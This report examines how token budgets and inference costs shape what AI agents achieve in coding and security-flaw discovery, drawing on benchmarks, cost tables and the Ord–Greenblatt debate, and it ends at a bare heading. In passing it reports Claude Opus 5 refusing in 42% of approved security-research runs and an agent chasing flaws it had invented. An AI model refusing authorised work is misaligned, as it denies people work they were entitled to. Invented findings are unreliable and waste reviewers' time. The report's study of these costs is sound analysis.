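Testing models with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens shows how much more they can do with the same number of tokens. Results with the larger budget are closer to what a well-funded company or attacker could achieve. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 13 months to grow sevenfold, but using 20 times as many tokens gives the same increase now. Comparing last year's model on a small budget with this year's on a large one would mix up gains from better models with gains from using more tokens.

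### One long attempt or many short ones?

In AISI's illustration, one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same tokens would pay for 25 attempts with 2 million each. If every short attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

> 1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

On these assumptions, short attempts are far better. But a model can also average 5% by always solving the same one task in twenty and never solving the rest. Repeating its attempts would leave its success rate at 5%, because if no short attempt can finish a task, 25 of them still have zero chance of success.

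On The Last Ones, a network attack task, one long attempt can achieve more than many short ones that use the same total number of tokens. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Fifty attempts with 2 million tokens each would also use 100 million tokens, but without completing the attack once, because each attempt would have to start again from outside the network and rediscover the passwords and weaknesses that the previous one had found.

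McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. The second and third columns below show the results at each test's largest budget. The ten attempts count as a success if any of them succeeded. For HealthBench, success means scoring above the median.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts start to do better |
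|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Attempts on the software tests were clearly not independent. If each of the ten short attempts at a SWE-Bench Pro task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. The actual figure was 70.1%, because the models kept failing the same tasks. Splitting the budget also lowered the success rate unless each attempt had at least 2–3 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro or 0.5–1 million on TerminalBench.

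Starting over helped much more on questions that require no tools. On these, the model has no half-finished program or partly explored network to lose, and a new attempt may take a different line of reasoning. The gain is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the ten answers.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, and Opus 4.6 also did so on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems, so a single problem can change the result, but the gain from splitting declined on all five tests.

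### The cheapest budget for a success

A larger budget can raise the success rate and still make each success more expensive. Irregular proposed using cost per success to judge whether an attack is economically feasible. In the joint study, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because very short attempts almost never succeeded. It later rose because more of the money went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal error or taken a wrong path.

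AISI's illustration can show how this happens. Suppose the success rate rises from 5% with a budget of 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, gaining 5.4 percentage points with each doubling. Suppose also that a million tokens cost $1 and every attempt uses its full budget.

| Token budget | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | $1.20 | 1.0% | $116 |
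| 2 million | $2 | 5.0% | $40 |
| 3 million | $3 | 8.1% | $37 |
| 10 million | $10 | 17.5% | $57 |
| 50 million | $50 | 30.0% | $167 |

In this example, the budget with the lowest cost per success is about 3 million tokens, far below the budget with the highest success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt adds $4,000 to the cost of 100 attempts and produces 12.5 more successes, or $320 per additional success. The actual costs would be somewhat lower because successful attempts stop early.

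The low average cost comes mostly from easy tasks. A company that wants to fix as many flaws as possible for $1,000 should make many short attempts. If it needs to know whether an attacker can break into one particular system, cheap successes on other systems don't help, and a deeper search may be worth $320 or even several thousand dollars.

### Programming jobs that take people weeks

Most software tests limit inference spending to $1 to $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI developed the MirrorCode test with METR to see what happens with much larger budgets. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

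The agent must rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original program any number of times, read its documentation, and check its own version against a set of example tests. The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and interpreters (programs that run code in another language). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest ones would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

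To solve a task, the agent's version must give exactly the same output as the original in every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, so the agent's version can't call it.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they did not meet the strict standard of passing them all. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

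When the benchmark launched in June, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. No tested model solved any of the largest tasks. When models failed a task, they usually still passed at least 90% of its tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks.

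Most of those launch results came from attempts limited to one billion tokens. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows seven days and ten billion tokens, which is 200 times the largest token budget in AISI's capture-the-flag study. It also leaves out the small programs and uses fewer programming languages, so Epoch AI warns against comparing its scores with the earlier ones.

Most of the original programs are public, so the models may have seen them during training. Epoch AI tested for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

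MirrorCode also gives an agent unusually good feedback, because the agent can run the original program whenever it is unsure how the program should behave. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that models can often complete very large software jobs if the results are easy to check. A commenter on the post suggests measuring such a job by how long each worker would need to stay on it if an unlimited number of people could take turns. By that measure, rebuilding a program command by command may be a long series of short tasks.

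That makes MirrorCode a weak guide to ordinary programming, where the customer often can't describe the right output in advance. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, apparently from METR staff, describes MirrorCode as less representative than METR's existing tasks. It adds that models were already solving part of MirrorCode during its development.

### A search that gets little feedback

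Security flaws in a program's business logic give an agent far fewer clues, because the program doesn't crash when it carries out a normal request that its owner's rules forbid. In one version of Graylog, a program for managing system logs, a user with read-only rights could create an access key for an administrator's account by entering the administrator's user ID. The program responded just as it does when users create keys for themselves.

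In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 real flaws of this kind and removed names and other clues that could help a model recognise the software. They gave six agents 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, once with the source code and once without. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found the flaw in 23% of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132.

The researchers then chose ten of the flaws that every agent had missed and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They also added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, making 160 planned attempts. The developers' safeguards blocked 21 of these, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, so the experiment did not measure that model's ability. Eight of the 139 attempts that ran succeeded, covering three of the ten flaws.

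Five of those eight successes finished within the old limits, so only three needed the extra time and money. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new to the test, had four successes in total, so at least one of the five quick successes came from an agent that had missed the same flaw before and found it on another try.

The dollar limit rose tenfold, but the usable increase was smaller. On Grav, a website-building program, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the 60-minute limit after spending $27.62, so it could not have used the full $50. In practice, the experiment tripled the time, whereas AISI raised its token limit 20-fold. The ten flaws were also among the hardest in the set, and each agent had only one attempt per setting. The results don't rule out that a much longer search would find more.

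But the records of the failed attempts show little sign of steady progress towards the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its hour on Grav testing ideas about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, none of which was the problem. On n8n, a program for automating office tasks, it tried 10,000 possible ID numbers and missed the broken permission rule. Another model, Kimi K2.6, used 138 tool calls on the wiki program XWiki and kept returning to old security flaws and to others it had made up.

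In the main test, the agent failed most often because it never worked out who should be allowed to do what. This was the reason for about 35% of the 1,353 failed attempts. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea, a program for sharing code, but missed the one in the test because it didn't realise that a software release it could read was still unpublished.

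## What does the spending yield on real software?

In recent studies, model fees for finding or reproducing one security flaw in real software range from about one to several hundred dollars. These fees are usually the smaller part of the cost, because people still have to check, report and fix what an agent finds.

### What a flaw costs

Reproducing an already fixed flaw is the easiest of these jobs. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on cloud servers and phones. For each flaw, the agent had to write a program that crashed the unpatched kernel. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) withheld the patch and gave their agents the source code of a flawed program and a place to start. The agents had to find an input that crashed the program. The ten tasks came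 from CyberGym, a collection of real flaws in open-source projects.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps, using 495 automatic checks. The checks look for broken rules, such as one user being able to read another user's files, rather than crashes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents and older tools on 24 projects or large parts of projects, then checked how many of the warnings were real.

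| Study | Task | Model and agent software | Success rate | Model fees | What the fees leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Crash the Linux kernel, given the patch | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 of 100 flaws | $4.02 per flaw tried | Finding the flaw; checking the crashes by hand |
| Pu and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.1 Codex | 47 of 100 flaws | $4.66 per flaw tried | The same |
| Lu and Chen | Crash a program, given a starting point | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 10 of 10 tasks | $0.86 per task | Choosing the starting point; the computers that test each input |
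| Lu and Chen | The same | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 8 of 10 tasks | $2.14 per task | The same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Break a security rule in an Android app | Five models | 124 of 500 runs | Median of $10.95 per run | Other computing; writing the checks; sorting and reporting flaws |
| Li and colleagues | List the flaws in a whole project | Claude Sonnet 3.5 in RepoAudit | About 7% of warnings real | $172.77 per project | Checking the warnings |
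| Li and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 80% of warnings real | $5.38 per project | The same |

The kernel figures include failed attempts, so the cost per success was $7.18 with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and $9.91 with GPT-5.1 Codex. Codex Max, the stronger model, cost less because it averaged 19 minutes per flaw instead of 34. With either model, failures cost more than twice as much as successes because the agent ran longer.

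The software around a model can affect results as much as the model does. In the CyberGym tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.86 per success in OpenCode but $9.87 in another agent, Cybench, where it solved five of the ten tasks. Cybench drops the oldest part of its record when it gets too long, so the model may have had to repeat work. Each agent tried each task only once, and any crash counted as a success. Under a stricter rule that the crash must not occur in the repaired program, OpenCode's score fell from ten to eight and Codex's from eight to five.

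Counting repeated discoveries also makes cheap runs look more productive than they are. The 500 runs on Android apps cost $6,973, or $56 per successful run. But the researchers could trace the 124 successes to only 19 different flaws, at $367 per flaw, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the successes. GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 of the 19 flaws on its own for $1,773. The other four agents cost $5,201 and added five flaws, or about $1,040 per additional flaw.

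Claude Opus 5 had the lowest cost per distinct flaw, at $111, although it refused to continue in 42% of its runs. It did so even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found only six flaws, at $125 each. A developer can find a few flaws cheaply with any of several models, but finding nearly all of them requires paying for a lot of duplicate work.

The $172.77 average for whole projects is a poor guide to current prices because it comes from a specialised tool, RepoAudit, running a 2024 model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. RepoAudit has the model trace possible paths through a program in a fixed way. With GPT-5.4, it cost $85.15 per project. Among general coding agents, Codex cost $5.38 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $9.67. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 read about 33 million tokens per project, compared with two million for Codex.

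The cheaper agents were also good at finding flaws. On a separate set of 155 known flaws in Java programs, Codex found 64% and Claude Code 82%, while none of the traditional scanners found more than 15%. Both agents missed more flaws in large files.

### Where the tokens go

Agents looking for flaws spend most of their tokens working out how the program behaves. Lu and Chen sorted nearly 33,000 model requests from 200 runs by purpose. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. The boundary between these two activities is unclear. Under an earlier version of the labels, the shares were 55.8% and 4.8%, but the total was about 60% both times.

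The same two activities accounted for 69% of the obstacles in the 67 failed runs, while trouble with tools or with writing the test input accounted for 9%. In 38 runs, the researchers saw no sign that the agent had received a result from testing an input, and all 38 failed.

Lu and Chen also tested four existing methods for making agents cheaper. In only 39 of 160 comparisons with an unaided agent, the method lowered the cost without losing the success, partly because some methods need a second model, which has its own fees. One method, which suggests likely flaws in advance, cut the main model's bill for Codex by 39%, but its own fees pushed the total 15% above the original. It also raised successes from eight to ten, so the cost per success fell slightly, from $2.68 to $2.48.

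The researchers then built a tool that saves what the agent has learned about the code, so it doesn't have to reread the same functions. On 20 tasks, this cut total costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without lowering success rates. The saving is useful but much smaller than the difference between the best and worst agent software.

### AISI's own cloud systems

Tests on old flaws can't show whether an agent would find new flaws in a system its owners already try to protect. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a test copy of the institute's research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data the researcher wasn't allowed to see.

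One model found a serious weakness for less than £150 in tokens. Reaching other users' data took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. The weakness also affected the live version of the platform, which the exercise never touched. The engineers have since fixed it.

The whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. For comparison, an engineer on £60,000 a year earns about £2,300 in two weeks, and staff from three of AISI's teams took part. The exercise is good evidence that model fees needn't stop an organisation from checking its own systems. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show what an attacker without inside access would have to pay.

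### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, describes the task as finding and patching flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that in the final round, the seven finalists' systems found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 43 (61%). They took an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that they supplied patches for 11 of these. In the semifinal a year earlier, competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws. DARPA has also given the final's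 detection rate as 86%, which would fit a total of 63 planted flaws instead of 70.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A success could be proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct assessment of a reported flaw, or a bundle of these. The $152 probably covers only model fees. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on models. If the $152 covered all computing, they would have had about 2,360 successes, or 33 for each of the 72 flaws they found. Seven teams with four kinds of success could have had only about 28 per flaw. If the $152 covered only model fees, they had about 540 successes, which is more plausible, and the total computing cost was about $665 per success.

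The cost per distinct flaw was much higher, about $5,000 ($359,000 divided by 72 flaws), because the teams searched the same code. A single team would have spent less but probably also missed some flaws that others found.

None of these figures includes the cost of developing the systems. DARPA (2024) set aside $29.5 million for prizes, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each contributed $350,000 in model credits, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA compares its $152 with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. But those payments are for real flaws that the company has confirmed, while the organisers planted three-quarters of the flaws in the final.

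### What software makers report

Mozilla credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 20 to 30 security fixes that Mozilla shipped per month in 2025. Mozilla also says there were almost no false alarms. Both claims are self-reported, and the total doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

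Still, the Firefox figure is unlikely to be the result of easy test tasks, since Mozilla's developers had been looking for flaws in the same program for years. Mozilla would have to publish its model fees and the hours its staff spent on the results before anyone else could calculate a cost per flaw.

### False alarms and checking

A security warning is of little use until someone checks it. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours classifying 355 false warnings, or about 25 minutes each. The next table applies this figure to every warning, real or false, to give a rough estimate of checking time. It covers all 24 projects for Codex and Claude Code, and the nine C and C++ projects for RepoAudit.

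| Tool | Warnings | Real flaws | Model fees per real flaw | Checking time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44 | 35 | $3.69 | about half an hour |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 28 | $8.29 | about 2 hours |
| RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 489 | about 37 | about $42 | about 5½ hours |

If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, checking Codex's warnings costs about 14 times as much as its model fees, and checking Claude Code's costs over 20 times as much, so false alarms matter more here than the price of tokens. Codex used about 32 tool commands per warning and Claude Code about 21, so some of the difference may come from Codex checking possible problems more thoroughly before reporting them.

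These numbers may make Codex look better than it is, because the researchers used Codex to judge most of the warnings. They checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94%. A maintainer who knows the code might also need less than 25 minutes, but few people know the code that well, and they usually have other work.

Many false alarms come from reading too little of the program. In one case, Claude Code warned that a Linux kernel function could stop without releasing some memory, but the function that had called it released the memory afterwards. Project-specific rules cause similar mistakes. Someone has to list the functions that a project uses to reserve and release memory, but when the researchers gave the agents such a list, Codex found 90% of the known flaws of this type and Claude Code found 96%.

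AISI had the same experience with its own platform. Asking a model to read the source code took the least preparation but the most human time overall. Some of the reported problems were deliberate design choices, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell these from real problems. Agents that tested their ideas on the running system took longer to set up but gave clearer results.

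Automatic checks can do some of this sorting, but people have to write them first. Even with AI help, Zhang and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each app, or 390 hours in total. At just $18 an hour, that work would cost as much as all their model fees. Developers can reuse the checks for later reports, but have to update them as the app changes. The checks also missed 5 of 24 flaws when the researchers ran their own working demonstrations of them.

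Deciding what to check requires knowing the app. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so a false location report is a serious security problem there, while in many other apps it would only be a nuisance. A general test for crashes would not detect it. In the Android study, all 124 successes broke a rule specific to the app, and none set off the general checks.

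### Disclosure and patching

People who find a flaw normally report it privately to the software's maintainers, who must confirm it before fixing it. Agents have made reports much easier to produce, but reading them still takes nearly as much work as before. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from two companies that handle such reports for software makers. The number of reports HackerOne received more than doubled after February 2026, and Bugcrowd's queues of unchecked reports grew by 334% in three weeks. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in open-source software, stopped taking submissions in March. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for reports in April.

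Many of the researchers' own findings stalled at this stage. Maintainers received reports of 23 previously unknown flaws and, by the time of publication, had confirmed 12 and fixed seven.

A fix protects users only once they install it. Pu and colleagues point out that Linux patches often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than six months, to reach the versions people install, such as Ubuntu and Android. Meanwhile, anyone can read the patch and look for the flaw it repairs. When their agent succeeded in reproducing a flaw, it took 12 minutes on average. Crashing a kernel is only the first step towards taking control of it, but defenders now have less time between publishing a fix and facing a working attack. Faster discovery of flaws could therefore leave users worse off for a while if patching doesn't speed up too.

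### Does more code mean more software?

The same gap between producing work and finishing it appears in ordinary programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who didn't, and measured coding activity in commits, or saved sets of changes.

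Tools that complete a line or a few lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The increases were smaller at later stages of development. MIT Sloan reports increases of up to 180% in coding activity, 50% in the number of projects and 30% in releases.

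The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. App downloads are a demanding test because people's time is limited and a new app may replace an old one. Downloads also don't capture internal company software or improvements to existing programs. But the drop from 180% to 30% happens before customers make any choice, so weak demand can't explain all of it.

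Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the parts of the work that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that extra AI effort is worth little without more human effort. A standard economic formula shows how strong the effect can be:

> output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

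A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1 ÷ 0.25), while the equal weights are an assumption for this example. If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. If human effort rises by 10% alongside the 180% rise in AI effort, output rises by about 36%.

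The estimate describes how developers worked with the tools of the time, and it could change. If agents took over testing, review and release, less of the work would depend on people. The estimate explains why a large increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software.

### Human review as the limit

Most software teams require a colleague to review proposed changes, called a pull request, before they become part of the program. The reviewer looks for mistakes and makes sure someone besides the author understands the new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company after management gave its developers a "2x mandate". AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

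The company dealt with this by relying more on automatic review, not by having people review faster. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled, and the company later let software approve some changes automatically. If the percentages and the 3.1-fold increase cover the same period, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold, and the number that people reviewed more than doubled.

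When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments, and the time from the first human review to the merge was about 20% longer. The number of correction rounds stayed about the same, so extra rounds don't explain the delay. The results come from one company, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their usefulness, since one large change can be split into several small ones.

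A wider study suggests that the loss of review is concentrated among a few very productive people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", who merge very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

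Most programmers who use AI still seem to have their work reviewed about as often as others do. That becomes hard to sustain when one person directs enough agents to produce hundreds of changes. A company can hire more reviewers, accept fewer changes, or rely on automatic checks. Automatic checks are the cheapest option, but maintainers' rejections of SWE-bench changes that passed the tests show that passing is a weak substitute for a colleague's approval.

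## Is AI work on software getting cheaper or dearer?

A given level of AI skill gets cheaper every year, but the best available skill has often become more expensive. In March 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, then its flagship, at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score on a general index of ability for $0.20 and $1.20, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Customers satisfied with March's quality could pay about a thirteenth as much per token, but those who wanted OpenAI's best model needed GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cost about five times as much per task as Luna even before Luna's price fell, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

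The difference matters for METR's time horizons, which come from the best models available at the time, run with generous budgets. If each new record costs much more than the last, a model might be able to do a month of programming long before anyone can afford to use it for that.

### Ord's case for rising hourly costs

METR lets a model keep working until extra spending stops helping, and often well beyond that, so its total spending is a poor guide to what a given horizon costs. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) instead uses a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money available for each task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Each model's curve rises and then flattens.

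Ord converts each point on a curve into an hourly cost:

> hourly cost = spending per task ÷ time horizon

The hours measure how long a person would take to do the work, not how long the agent runs. A model that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

On this chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the money and the task length leaves their ratio unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. For each model, Ord draws the leftmost line that touches the curve and calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less than 10%.

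Ord also marks a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the horizon would take about a thousand times as much money. He acknowledges that the 1% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a cutoff is needed because METR ran some models much further into the flat part of the curve than others.

The next table gives his main figures. The last column multiplies the hourly cost by the task length, where he states one.

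| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Cheapest | $120 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

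An agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so o3 would cost $1,050 per success at its full horizon, compared with the $180 the engineer would charge for the same task.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on growth in spending that can't continue. He expects practical use of agents to fall further behind the published horizons.

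METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of o1, an earlier model, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. If they were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $8 an hour at its sweet spot and $70 at its full horizon, and GPT-5 would cost $24 on two-hour tasks, all cheaper than the engineer. Ord also had only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some curves jump at the very end because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget was nearly gone, which makes the saturation points harder to place. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, but longer horizons still go with more spending.

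The method can also overstate costs even when the prices are right. The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, while the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths. If raising the limit from $20 to $100 lets a model finish a few eight-hour tasks, its fitted horizon might rise from 1.5 hours to 2. Ord's method would then divide $100 by two hours and give an hourly cost of $50. But the model may spend only $10 on an ordinary two-hour task, or $5 an hour, because it finishes well below the limit.

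### Longer tasks or a larger share of human cost?

Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with pointing out that an agent's cost should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt notes that longer tasks cost more whoever does them. A person takes about twice as long on a task that is twice as big, and an agent likewise needs more tokens. Greenblatt expects each model's costs to follow this pattern up to a certain task length, then climb steeply. A better model mainly raises that limit.

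On this view, progress counts as inference scaling only when it comes from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. Those gains run out as the fraction approaches 100%, because the customer could then hire the person instead. Gains made while the fraction stays constant can continue as long as models improve.

Greenblatt's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but provide no evidence about how real models behave. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant fraction of human cost, with some exceptions in competition mathematics.

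A worked example shows where the two views differ. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour. Last year's model has a 50% horizon of one hour and costs $6 per attempt, and this year's model has a four-hour horizon. The last two columns give two possible prices for this year's model.

| | Last year's model | This year's model at $24 | This year's model at $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
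| Cost of an attempt | $6 | $24 | $240 |
| Cost per hour of human work | $6 | $6 | $60 |
| Fraction of the engineer's cost | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $12 | $48 | $480 |
| Engineer's cost for the same task | $120 | $480 | $480 |

If the bill is $24, it has quadrupled only because the task is four times as long. If the bill is $240, it has grown 40-fold, with a factor of 4 from the longer task and a factor of 10 from inference scaling. That tenfold increase eliminates the agent's cost advantage, since each success now costs $480 with either the agent or the engineer. Another tenfold rise would make the agent cost ten times as much as the engineer.

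Ord and Greenblatt would both be worried by the $240 model and not by the $24 one. Greenblatt's fraction is Ord's hourly cost divided by the engineer's wage. Ord himself says that if task lengths and costs both tripled every year, agents would stay equally competitive with people. They therefore disagree about what has happened to real prices, not about how to judge them.

Ord's figures for GPT-5 resemble the expensive case. An attempt at a two-hour task costs about 25 times as much as an attempt at a 45-minute one, because the task is 2.7 times as long and each hour costs 9 times as much. But this compares one model at two budgets, and Greenblatt also expects any single model to become expensive near its limit. The relevant trend is the one between models, which is ambiguous in Ord's chart. Grok 4 (2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) both cost 40 cents an hour at their best, and much of the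 upward slope comes from OpenAI's models, whose prices are doubtful.

Some later evidence favours Greenblatt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit nearly perfectly for $251. The job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, so the rebuild cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work (assuming 40-hour weeks), or at most 3% of Ord's $120. If hourly costs had kept rising with task length, a job of several weeks should have cost far more per hour than the hour-long tasks on Ord's chart. However, gotree is an unusually easy program to check, and an agent given a vague request might try many more wrong approaches before finding the right one.

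### What data would settle the dispute

The best evidence would be two curves for each set of tasks, one for people and one for each generation of agents, showing the results they achieve at every level of spending. METR (2026) defined several measures that such curves would make possible. One of them corresponds closely to the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt:

> human-relative cost = what a person must spend to reach a score ÷ what the agent must spend to reach it

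Counting only the price of an attempt, the ratio in the worked example is 20 for both last year's model and the $24 model, and 2 for the $240 model. If the ratio at each new model's horizon stayed about the same for several generations, Greenblatt would be right, while a steady fall would support Ord. Researchers could also cap each model's spending at, say, 5% of the human cost and see whether the horizon still doubles as quickly.

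METR warns that these curves are hard to measure. People and agents may work differently if they know their budget in advance, so estimating results for several budgets from one long run can give different answers from doing a separate run for each budget. Spending should also include the cost of running experiments, for example, not just tokens and wages. A rise in reliability from 95% to 100% can also be worth much more than a rise from 40% to 45%.

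Total token counts allow only a rough estimate of the bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding agents working on open-source Python projects, at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. When the model did little thinking, 90% of the tokens were text it had already read, which providers bill at a large discount. The text it wrote made up 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. Those shares imply that an estimate based only on the total, assuming equal amounts of new input and output, would be about nine times the actual bill, or about twelve times at the highest thinking effort. If newer agents reread more text than older ones, the same assumption would also distort the trend in costs.

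The wording of a request also affects costs. On one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given the original problem report succeeded 47% of the time with low effort and 99% with high effort. With ten descriptions of the same problem that were more structured, the average success rate was 99.6%. A customer can sometimes get reliable results by describing the problem more clearly instead of using more computation, so a fair comparison must give every model the same instructions.

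METR has started to measure both curves for one kind of work, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective than agents. The Decoder points out that the study covers agents working alone, although AI researchers usually work with them. A person who knows when to hand a problem to an agent might do better than either alone at every budget.

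### The price of a given score

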